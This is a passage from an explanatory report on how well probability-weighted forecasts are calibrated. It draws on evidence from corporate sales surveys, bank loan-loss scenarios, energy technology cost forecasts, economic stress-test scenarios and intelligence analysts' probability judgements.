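The weighted average is 4%, and the expected miss is 3.6 points. If this manager missed by 18 points, sales would either fall by 14% or grow by 22%, both well outside the range of the five scenarios. Barrero found that managers also underestimated how often they would miss by 10 to 20 points. Misses of that size were not unusual, so the gap between expected and actual misses is not only due to a few disasters raising the average.

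The managers still had some ability to judge uncertainty. Those who gave wider distributions made larger errors, as stock analysts with wider ranges did. But managers underestimated their average error by a roughly constant amount, however uncertain they were. They also expected recent conditions to last longer than they did. For each extra percentage point of sales growth in the latest quarter, they overestimated the next year's growth by an additional 0.2 points.

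Barrero found that managers were similarly overconfident at private and publicly traded companies, and at companies with and without a chief executive from a family of major shareholders. If managers were overconfident mainly because their interests differed from owners', these groups should have differed more. Errors in the reported sales figures could have exaggerated the misses, but Barrero argues that they are unlikely to explain the result.

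*Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2020) examined a much larger survey, in which the US Census Bureau collected five-point forecasts from 35,000 manufacturing plants. Managers' ranges were again much too narrow, but their average forecasts predicted results better than statistical models that used past data. In Norway, by contrast, a simple forecast from past fields beat the oil companies' experts. One possible reason for the difference is that plant managers were forecasting a business they already ran, with no approval at stake, while the oil companies were forecasting fields that had yet to produce anything.

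These surveys are among the closest substitutes for a record of weighted technology scenarios, because respondents choose several outcomes and give each a probability. They suggest that the bull and bear cases in a typical three-case forecast could be much too close together even if the weighted average is accurate. But Barrero tested the overall spread of the five outcomes, not whether outcomes given a 10% probability happened 10% of the time. The forecasts were also for only one year ahead, and most were about established businesses.

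### Banks' weights for loan losses

Many banks have to use probability-weighted scenarios in their accounts. IFRS 9, an international accounting standard that took effect in 2018, requires companies to estimate losses on loans before borrowers default. The estimate must be unbiased and weight a range of possible outcomes by their probability. Banks commonly describe several paths for the economy, estimate the losses on each and average them. American banks' domestic accounts follow different rules.

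The weights matter because a recession usually adds more to loan losses than a boom subtracts. Suppose a bank expects to lose £80 million in a bull case, £100 million in a base case and £250 million in a bear case. With weights of 25/50/25, the expected loss is

0.25 × 80 + 0.50 × 100 + 0.25 × 250 = £132.5 million.

A bank that used only its base case would recognise £32.5 million less in expected losses. Moving one percentage point of probability from the base case to the bear case adds £1.5 million to the expected loss and reduces profit before tax by the same amount. Managers who want to report a higher profit therefore have a reason to underweight the bear case. In a good year, they may prefer to overweight it so that they can release the extra provision later. Auditors and regulators can question the weights, but a single outcome will rarely prove them wrong.

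Comparing a bank's expected loan losses with its actual losses would not test its scenario weights alone, because the estimate also depends on how the bank thinks a recession would affect its borrowers. During the 2020 pandemic, for example, many economies shrank sharply, but governments supported wages and banks let borrowers postpone payments, so fewer loans failed than is normal in such a deep recession. A bank could have given a recession far too little weight and still have estimated its losses reasonably well.

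A better test would compare the weights with what happened to the economy. For example, a scorer could check where unemployment and house prices in 2020 fell among the scenarios that banks used at the end of 2019. Each scenario usually represents a range of possible outcomes, so the scorer would also need to know that range. Banks in the same country face the same recession, so the test would need forecasts from many years and countries.

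## Technology, energy and economic forecasts

Forecasts of battery prices or economic growth are easier to check than banks' scenario weights, because statisticians and market analysts publish the actual figures every year. Some forecasters have also given percentiles or high and low cases for these quantities.

Few other technology forecasts come with probabilities, so reviewers can usually mark old ones only as right or wrong. The research firm Gartner did attach probabilities for years, often 0.7 or 0.8, to the planning assumptions in its reports on information technology. Counting how many of the assumptions rated 0.8 came true would directly test their calibration, but nobody appears to have published such a count. The best evidence comes from energy forecasts.

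### Experts on wind and battery costs

*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind power experts on how far the cost of wind electricity would fall. In the median scenario, which was much like a base case, costs would fall by 24–30% by 2030 and by 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. The experts gave a 10% chance to a scenario much like a bull case, in which costs would fall by more than 40% by 2030 and more than 50% by 2050.

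Costs then fell much faster than the experts had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier survey had forecast. The earlier median forecast was a fall of about 35% to 41%, so the new central forecast was a fall of roughly two-thirds from the cost at the time of the first survey. Five years earlier, the experts had given only a 10% chance to any fall of more than half.

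Even a well-calibrated forecaster sometimes has to make a revision like the wind experts'. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should expect to still give it 10%, on average, after learning more. They should therefore raise the chance to 50% or more at most one time in five, since 0.2 × 50% = 10%. The wind experts' revision suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it. Actual costs in 2050 may also differ from what they now expect.

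Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that experts expected wind energy costs to fall by 37–49% between 2019 and 2050. Earlier experts had expected a similar percentage fall by 2050, but from a much higher starting cost.

Concern for their reputations may make experts cautious. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though this has already happened with solar power.

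Forecasts of battery prices have missed in the same direction. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices reached that level in 2024.

### Experts' ranges against past trends

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues were the first to systematically compare experts' cost ranges with ranges calculated from past trends. They generated forecasts up to ten years ahead for six energy technologies, using only the information available in various past years, and compared them with actual costs in 2019. Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so 90% of the actual costs should have fallen within the ranges.

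The model-based ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre linked to the study. But both experts and models were usually too pessimistic, with median forecasts higher than the actual costs for five of the six technologies.

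Five medians out of six being too high is weak evidence of a general bias. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the six would be too high about 11% of the time. The six technologies were also not independent, since many benefited from the same climate policies and growing markets. The researchers warn against concluding that models do better in most cases. The finding that experts' ranges were too narrow is easier to believe, because it matches the results for finance chiefs and oil companies.

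Each model in the comparison uses one of two rules. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings reduce it to 0.8³, or 51% of its original level.

A trend also provides a range. In a simple version of Moore's law, the cost drifts down at a steady rate but also moves up or down at random each year. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is

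σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical random movement and m is the number of past years that the forecaster used to estimate the trend. The random movements contribute σ²τ. The rest comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecaster looks.

Suppose a technology that costs $100 today has become about 10% cheaper each year for ten years, with random movements of about 10%:

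| | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | $59 | $38 to $93 |
| In 10 years | $35 | $17 to $73 |

Even after ten years of fairly steady decline, the top of the ten-year range is more than four times the bottom. Half of the variance at ten years comes from uncertainty about the trend itself, which an expert who is confident that the trend will continue could easily overlook. In Meng and colleagues' 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

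Readers can also assume that a published range covers more outcomes than it does. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range shows the average size of the error, not a confidence limit. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, such a range contains only about 58% of outcomes, and a P10 to P90 range would be about 2 to 18 cents.

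### Testing a trend on the past

Researchers can apply a trend rule to data up to 1990, compare its forecast for 2000 with what happened, and repeat this for many years and technologies. They cannot do the same with experts, who already know what happened. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) used this approach to estimate the typical error of trend forecasts, combining data from many technologies because the history of any single one is too short. Researchers have since tested related methods on more than 50 technologies, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*.

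Researchers can check calibration by finding the percentile of the forecast at which each actual cost fell. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles should be evenly spread. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) applies this test to forecasts of wind turbine costs, which tended to be too high, as did the experts' forecasts.

The researchers then used simulations to check whether luck could explain the pattern. They generated artificial cost histories in which the model was correct and measured how uneven the percentiles were in each. The real percentiles were almost always within the limits that contained 95% of the simulations, so the researchers judged the model adequate. They found no clear evidence of miscalibration, which is weaker than showing that the forecasts were well calibrated. Each forecast used a five-year window of data, and these windows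 overlapped, so the forecasts were not fully independent tests of the model.

Another weakness of Wright's law is that the forecaster must also predict production. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that battery prices have fallen by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, while production has grown by 60% a year. From these two trends, it projects a pack price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. But if production grew at that rate from 2024 to 2050, it would increase about 200,000-fold and the price would fall below one dollar. A price of $27 implies only about four doublings of cumulative production after 2024, so the forecast depends heavily on when growth slows.

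New technologies have no production history from which to calculate a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, developed by Sievert and others in 2024, that asks experts to rate things they are better able to judge: how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation they need. Researchers then use data on older technologies to convert the ratings into a range of likely cost reductions per doubling of cumulative production. In a test on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. This is promising, but the test covered only three technologies, all with known histories, and very wide ranges would also overlap with most costs.

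### Ranges built from a forecaster's own errors

Many organisations have published central forecasts without probabilities for long enough to build up a record of errors. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published its *Annual Energy Outlook* since the early 1980s. Each edition has a reference case for quantities such as oil production and electricity sales, and other scenarios based on different assumptions. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the agency's past errors were a better guide to the uncertainty in its forecasts than its scenarios were.

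A range built from past errors is simple to calculate. Suppose an agency forecasts that natural gas will cost $5 in five years. An analyst collects the agency's earlier five-year gas price forecasts and measures how far each one missed. For prices, Kaack and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so that forecasting double the actual price and forecasting half of it count as equal errors. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the P10 and P90 are 1.28 × 0.4 = 0.51 below and above the forecast on that scale, which gives a range of $3.00 to $8.30. The analyst repeats the calculation for each number of years ahead, because forecasts further ahead tend to have larger errors.

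Kaack and colleagues tested four versions of this idea on 18 quantities. They built the ranges from forecasts and outcomes up to 2002, then tested them on the 2003 to 2014 editions of the *Outlook*. They used a score called the CRPS, which is better when ranges are both narrow and close to the outcome.

| How the range was built | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Bell curve around the reference case, as wide as past errors | 9 |
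| Past errors, shifted to centre on the reference case | 4 |
| Bell curve around the reference case, as wide as past changes in the quantity | 3 |
| Past errors, unshifted | 2 |

The bell curve based on past errors scored better than the agency's scenarios for all 18 quantities. For this comparison, Kaack and colleagues used the reference case and the highest and lowest figures from any scenario in each year. On average, the range from lowest to highest contained 14% of the actual values. If errors followed a bell curve centred on the reference case, the range would have to be about seven times wider to contain 80%.

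The agency never gave its scenarios probabilities or said that they would contain 80% of outcomes. It designed them to show how the forecast changes when a few assumptions change. The reference case also assumes that laws stay the same, so it is not quite a forecast, although the agency treats it as one when it reviews its own errors. The 14% figure therefore shows how badly a reader could go wrong by treating a published high and low case as the limits of what is likely, not that the agency was overconfident. The range between the cases also varied greatly between editions and tended to be wider when the agency published more scenarios, and the number of scenarios has little to do with how uncertain the future is.

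The central forecasts were not very accurate either. For 10 of the 18 quantities, a forecast of no change from the latest value was more accurate than the reference case. This was true of electricity sales, for example, because their growth had almost stopped. A straight line through recent data was clearly more accurate than the reference case for eight quantities, but Kaack and colleagues chose the length of the line after seeing which length worked best.

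Correcting the energy agency's forecasts for past bias usually made them worse. It improved the central forecast only for coal production and residential energy use. But for the Norwegian oil fields, reducing every mean forecast by about a fifth removed most of the bias. This is possibly because oil companies had the same reason to be optimistic each time they wanted a project approved, while the energy agency's errors came from changes in the market that did not repeat. A forecaster with a long record can find out which situation applies by calculating a correction from older forecasts and testing it on newer ones.

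About 30 annual editions is a small sample, and the test period covers little more than a decade. Several editions also forecast the same year, so one surprise in the gas market can produce many errors. Kaack and colleagues accept that their ranges would fail if energy markets became much more or less predictable. A bell curve may also underestimate the chance of extreme errors, which are common in energy forecasts.

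Forecasters without a long record have two alternatives. If they use a statistical model, they can run it on successive periods of older data and record how far it misses, a method described in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2014). If they rely on judgement, they can use how much the quantity itself has changed over similar periods. This second method scored best for only three of the energy quantities but came second for eight. The battery forecaster could calculate how much battery sales have varied over past five-year periods and check whether a range of 20 to 120 million looks too narrow.

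### Economic scenarios weighted by past performance

Central banks have tried both probability ranges and scenarios. The Bank of England pioneered the fan chart, which surrounds a central forecast with bands of stated probability (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, 2025). In a 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping the fan charts and publishing alternative scenarios. Scenarios may explain the risks better, but they are harder to score if they have no probabilities attached.

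The Federal Reserve publishes scenarios for its stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a recession. Each test from 2015 to 2018 had a baseline, an adverse and a severely adverse scenario. In *Optimal Regime-Switching Density Forecasts*, Moramarco (2021) investigated how much weight to give these scenarios in forecasts of American economic growth.

Moramarco first turned the Federal Reserve's scenarios into forecasting models. For example, he took annual growth rates of 2.1%, −2.1% and −6.3% from the 2018 test. He then built a model in which the economy moves between three states with those average growth rates, and estimated from the data how likely each state is in the next quarter. He did the same for the other three tests, and made a second version of each model with two extra states for recoveries. Five more models used no scenarios and estimated the growth rates from the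 data. This made 13 models, eight of them based on the scenarios.

Moramarco then used a computer to choose the weights for the 13 models. For each quarter from 1978 to 2017, it found the weights that would have worked best over the previous ten years and used them to forecast the next quarter. Moramarco did this twice, judging the weights once by how much probability they put on the growth rates that occurred and once by how well calibrated they made the forecasts.

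| Forecast | Calibration test (p-value) | Average probability density at the actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, equal across numbers of states | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Weights chosen for probability on the outcome | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Weights chosen for calibration | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Simple model without scenarios | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A p-value below 0.05 is evidence of poor calibration, and a higher density is better. Choosing the weights from past performance therefore improved calibration compared with fixed weights.

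The value of the Federal Reserve's scenarios depended on the aim of the weighting and the period. When the computer weighted the models to put high probability on the outcome, the eight scenario-based models got less than 10% of the weight on average. They had no weight from the end of 1990 until 2006, then their share rose to 61% in 2010, after the financial crisis. When the computer weighted the models for calibration, the scenario-based models got about a third of the weight on average, and between 75% and 100% from 2009 to 2017.

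None of the eight scenario-based models was well calibrated on its own. One likely reason is that Moramarco fixed their growth rates almost exactly, so the data could not correct them. The Federal Reserve had chosen those rates to put banks under strain, not to represent the usual range of growth. The three-state models also had no state for rapid growth, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the models with recoveries were poorly calibrated too. Combining models worked better because it spread probability over more growth rates.

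Economists wrote the scenarios between 2014 and 2018, when they already knew about the 2008 crisis, and Moramarco used them to forecast growth from 1978 onwards. The results therefore don't show how the scenarios would have performed in real time. The task was also easier than most strategy forecasts, because each forecast was for growth over a full year and three of the four quarters had already happened.

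The scenarios may not have been necessary either. The simple model in the table projects growth from its recent values and allows for occasional large surprises. It passed the calibration test and assigned more probability to the actual outcomes than any of the combinations did. Moramarco's combinations also passed a test of whether large misses came in clusters, but the simple model narrowly failed it. However, Moramarco tried several simple models and this was one of the best, so its advantage may partly be luck.

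### Weights that match another forecast

Adrian and colleagues propose a way to weight scenarios without waiting for outcomes. They start with a statistical forecast that assigns a probability to every growth rate, then choose the weights that make the combined scenarios match that forecast as closely as possible. They also add a broad catch-all scenario, whose weight can show whether the other scenarios leave something out.

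They applied the method to the scenarios that Federal Reserve staff prepared in December 2007 for growth in 2008. The statistical forecast came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 27% |
| Stronger demand and better exports | 1.9% | 27% |
| Catch-all | 1.4% | 27% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 8% |
| Four other scenarios | 1.0% to 1.7% | 11% in total |

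The American economy shrank by more than 2% during 2008. Even the credit crunch scenario was much too mild, and the staff had no scenario for a severe recession. The large weight on the catch-all was a useful warning. It equalled the baseline's weight, which was the most that Adrian and colleagues allowed for any scenario.

The weights are hard to interpret as the probabilities of the stories. The export scenario has more than three times the weight of the credit crunch, but the method uses no information about exports or credit. The export scenario's weight is high because its growth rate helps to reproduce the upper part of the statistical forecast. Another story with the same growth rate would have received the same weight.

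The weights also depend on which statistical forecast the analyst chooses. The baseline scenario of December 2018 had a weight of 64% with the New York forecast and 89% with a forecast from the Federal Reserve Board. If the statistical forecast is wrong, the weights will reproduce its errors. The New York forecast for 2008 had a P10 of −1.7%, so even a perfect match to it would have given a severe recession a low probability.

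### Steady bias and sudden shocks

Oil companies in Norway were too optimistic about their fields, while wind and battery experts were too pessimistic about their technologies. Forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to *How predictable is technological progress?*. So forecasters cannot assume that energy costs will always be lower than experts expect.

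The difference may come from how companies make the products. Factories produce solar panels and battery cells in huge numbers, and each batch is a chance to cut costs, whereas builders have to adapt a nuclear plant or an oil field to its site. The 2030 forecasts by Meng and colleagues fit this explanation. The models forecast lower costs than the experts did for technologies that consist of many small, similar units, and higher costs for the others. Actual costs in 2030 will show whether the experts were too pessimistic about batteries and solar panels and too optimistic about large plants.

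Successful technologies may also be easier to study, because researchers need years of cost data to test a forecast, and a battery design that never leaves the laboratory has no market price. A study of failed technologies might show that experts were too optimistic about many of them.

The most damaging errors in forecasts of economic growth come from sudden shocks. Forecasters can account for these shocks by giving more probability to very low growth. Lowering every growth forecast instead would make the forecasts for most years worse without predicting when the next recession will start.

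Both problems apply to the battery document's scenarios. If battery prices again fall faster than expected, sales may be higher than forecast in all three cases, which is a reason to raise all of them. A recession could still cut sales sharply, which is a reason to make the bear case worse. Shocks affect technology costs too. Solar prices rose in early 2021 when polysilicon, a raw material for the panels, became much more expensive. Automatically lowering a solar price forecast for that year to correct for past pessimism could have made it less accurate.

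## Forecasts in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts spend much of their time forecasting sudden shocks, such as wars, coups and broken alliances. Some attach probabilities to their forecasts, and a few agencies have let researchers compare them with what happened. A study of Canadian intelligence reports found that the forecasts were accurate and, if anything, too cautious. A survey of almost 2,000 military officers and civilian officials found extreme overconfidence in their answers.

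Both studies use the version of the Brier score that counts only one side of a yes-or-no question. On this scale, someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

### Canadian intelligence reports

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior officials across the Canadian government. In internal versions of their reports, they put a number after each forecast, such as 1/10 after "very unlikely", but the finished reports contained only the words. Mandel later explained in the magazine Policy Options that the numbers reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean.

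Fewer than half of the judgements in the reports reached the main analysis:

| Stage | Judgements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that did not depend on another event | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| After removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

Two experts from outside the division decided whether each event had happened. They coded separate sets of forecasts, apart from 50 that both coded, and agreed on 90% of those 50.

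The average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes divided into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The uncertainty term, 0.240, is the score from giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The analysts' discrimination lowered the score by 0.182, and their miscalibration raised it by 0.016. Of the forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%.

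Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence. Events that analysts thought likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes improved calibration by replacing 75% with 90% and 90% with 100%, and by lowering probabilities under 50% in the same way. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to 5. They chose the correction after seeing the outcomes, so it might work less well on new forecasts. It also turns a 90% forecast into certainty, which would be dangerous for anyone who has to plan for the event not happening.

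The forecasts that Mandel and Barnes left out could include failures. When they added those with ambiguous outcomes, giving each outcome a value between 0 and 1, the average score rose to 0.090. When they added forecasts with words such as "could" or "might", and treated each as a 50% forecast, it was 0.097. Both scores are still good, but the second check is lenient because a 50% forecast never scores worse than 0.25. If readers took "might" to mean 80% and the event did not happen, the forecast as they understood it would score 0.64.

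Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 3,622 forecasts that analysts expressed in words. Only 2,013 were worded precisely enough to convert into numbers. These forecasts also showed very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence.

The people who read the reports may have received less accurate forecasts than the score of 0.074 suggests, because that score is based on the analysts' numbers, which policymakers never saw. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about ten years of the Canadian research and added a new analysis. It found that the forecasts lost a substantial amount of accuracy if readers relied on their own interpretations of the probability words.

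### Officials' answers to survey questions

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports on 63,130 judgements collected from 1,894 people at four institutions that train national security officials, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. About three-quarters were serving in the military, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each person assessed 30 to 40 statements, giving the probability that each was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

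When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman compared the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting team that Tetlock helped to lead, and with 775 members of the public recruited online. The volunteers answered different questions from the officials, while the members of the public took the same survey as one group of officials.

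| Stated probability | True for officials | True for tournament volunteers | True for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. They did know something, because statements that they considered more probable were true more often. But their overconfidence cost them more than their knowledge gained. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. With 57% of the statements true, the average is

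0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.35.

If the officials had given these statements a 57% chance, they would have scored 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Officials were also biased towards believing whatever statement the survey presented. Friedman asked one randomly chosen group for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and another group for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should total no more than 100%, but across 280 pairs of questions the total averaged 110%. An unlucky choice of questions cannot explain this, because the result does not depend on which statements were true. Support theory cannot explain it either, because it predicts a total of 100% for two complementary events. The bias raised each answer by about 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the 33-point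 gap for statements given a 90% chance.

A short warning reduced the overconfidence. Friedman had 689 randomly chosen people read a note before the survey, and reading it took them two minutes on average. The note said that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. The average Brier score was 0.274 for people who read the note and 0.291 for those who did not. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving probabilities closer to 50%.

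Both groups still did worse than someone would have by answering 50% to every question. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The same warning would probably have made the Canadian forecasts worse, because those analysts were already too cautious.

### Why the two records differ

The surveys asked mostly about facts, but Friedman also collected 2,546 forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Officials were even more overconfident about these, so the type of question cannot explain why the survey results differ from those of the Canadian reports, which contained forecasts. Unfamiliarity with numbers does not seem to explain the difference either. When a random group of officials answered in words, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

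Analysts' freedom to choose what they forecast probably matters more. A Canadian analyst with no idea what would happen could often write about something else, while the survey asked officials about every topic on its list. Very few of the Canadian forecasts had probabilities between 40% and 60%. Mandel and Barnes see this as a sign that analysts tried to be informative, but it could also mean that they made no forecast when they were unsure.

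Mandel and Barnes tested whether the analysts had chosen easy topics. In the follow-up, forecasts that the reports presented as key judgements were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts with probabilities of at most 5% or at least 95%, which should have been the easiest, discriminated less well than the others. In the original study, analysts were more underconfident about difficult questions than about easy ones, so easy questions cannot be the main reason for their underconfidence. But all these tests compare forecasts that the same analysts chose to make, so a stronger test would give the same questions to outsiders.

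The choice of which forecasts to score can also distort the measure of forecasters' skill. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues studied 14 documents, including two US National Intelligence Estimates and forecasts from the private firms Stratfor and Jane's. The documents expressed uncertainty in words, so experienced readers estimated the intended probabilities. Other people judged what had happened.

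The calibration error for these documents was 0.018, almost the same as the Canadian 0.016. But the forecasts explained only 28% of the uncertainty in the outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian forecasts. Lehner and colleagues attribute the low figure to the documents' focus, which was mostly on events that the writers considered likely. Of the forecasts, 61% had probabilities between 70% and 90%. Forecasts that are all about 75% cannot show how well a writer separates likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration is therefore a fairer way to compare sets of reports, and the Canadian analysts' calibration was not unusual.

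Forecasters are not always severely overconfident when someone else sets them difficult questions. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. The tournament's sponsor, a US intelligence research agency, chose the questions and tried to leave out events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. On average, volunteers were 65.4% confident in the outcome they considered most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Extreme forecasts were less reliable. When volunteers were certain of an outcome, it happened only 84% of the time.

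These volunteers had advantages that the officials lacked. Most spent several hours a week on research. They could revise their forecasts as news arrived, and they regularly saw their scores. Moore and colleagues also assigned people at random to work alone or in an online team of about 15, with or without an hour of probability training.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
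|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Teamwork mainly made the forecasts more accurate, while training mainly made people less confident. Together they removed most of the overconfidence, which was small to begin with. The experiment cannot show how much the same methods would have helped the officials, whose overconfidence was many times greater.

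Mandel and Barnes suggest that the Canadian analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. Managers reviewed every forecast, and other experts usually commented on the drafts. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that analysts were more underconfident about issues that mattered more to policymakers. But nobody has tested it by comparing an agency's forecasts before and after review. Friedman points out that group discussion can also leave individual errors unchanged or make them worse.

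Specialist knowledge may explain the Canadian analysts' discrimination better than it explains their caution. They normally had postgraduate degrees, and many had worked or travelled in the regions they covered, while the officials answered questions about a much wider range of subjects. Senior Canadian analysts discriminated better than junior ones, but the two groups were about equally underconfident. In the tournament, volunteers who considered themselves expert on a question were not noticeably more accurate or better calibrated. Giving specialists and generalists the same questions would test the effect of expertise much better than relying on people's opinions of their own expertise.

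Researching and writing a full report does not guarantee good forecasts. In the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), Manger and van der Weide scored 105 reports from a four-week course for analysts in the Netherlands armed forces. The trainees used published sources and a standard method of analysis. Their average Brier score was 0.185 (lower is better). Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored about 0.2.

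The trainees' forecasts showed a bias similar to the officials' tendency to believe statements. Events generally happened less often than the trainees predicted, and those they gave an even chance happened only 28% of the time. Reports that raters scored higher for their use of evidence and argument were more likely to be right. The trainees were beginners on a course, so the study cannot show how an agency's normal review would have changed their forecasts.

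An agency could separate many of these explanations by recording each analyst's probability on first seeing the question, again after the research, and again after a manager's review. The likely reason for any improvement would be the research if overconfidence disappeared after that step, or the review if it disappeared only then.

### Words and numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this and measures how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers.

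"The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment" tested how much accuracy 888,328 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project would lose if they were sorted into categories like those that intelligence agencies use. It tried seven categories, based on a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certain", then three, based on low, moderate and high confidence, and then two, based on phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is likely. Each time, it replaced every forecast with the middle of its category and calculated how much the Brier score worsened. The scores of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters each year, worsened far more than those of other forecasters.

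| Categories | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Average increase, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, on the current US intelligence scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two | 31.4% | 562.0% |

A few questions raise the superforecasters' averages. Their median loss was 1.7% on the current intelligence scale and 142% with two categories.

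Good forecasters lose more accuracy when their forecasts are rounded into a few categories, because they can often justify a probability close to 0 or 100%. If an event has a 98% chance, a forecast of 98% has an expected score of 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.020, where lower is better. Rounding to one of three categories changes the forecast to 83.3%. This adds the square of the difference, 0.147² ≈ 0.022, and more than doubles the expected score. If the event has a 70% chance, the same rounding raises the expected score by only about 8%.

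This test favors probabilities expressed in words because it assumes that every reader knows the middle of each category, but in practice readers disagree. Lehner and colleagues asked three people what probability a National Intelligence Estimate gave to Turkey eliminating a Kurdish militant group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The three answers were 30%, 50% and 70%.

Such disagreements make it hard to score reports that contain no numbers. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market in which analysts traded on the same questions. Five other analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. These estimates were less accurate than the market's prices, with an average Brier score of 0.252 against 0.188.

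The reports may have been more accurate than they appeared. Mandel (2019) notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that the five readers first made their own forecasts, which scored 0.194. Their estimates of what the reports implied correlated strongly with those forecasts. The estimates may therefore partly reflect the readers' own opinions, so we cannot tell from the study whether the market was more accurate than the reports.

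A strategy document that gives its cases weights of 25%, 50% and 25% avoids this problem. On the Netherlands armed forces' scale, "unlikely" covers anything from 10% to 40%. In the earlier example of two battery factories, the large factory was the better choice until the probability of the bear case passed about 36%, so a manager who learned only that the bear case was "unlikely" would not know which factory to build.

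### From single events to scenarios

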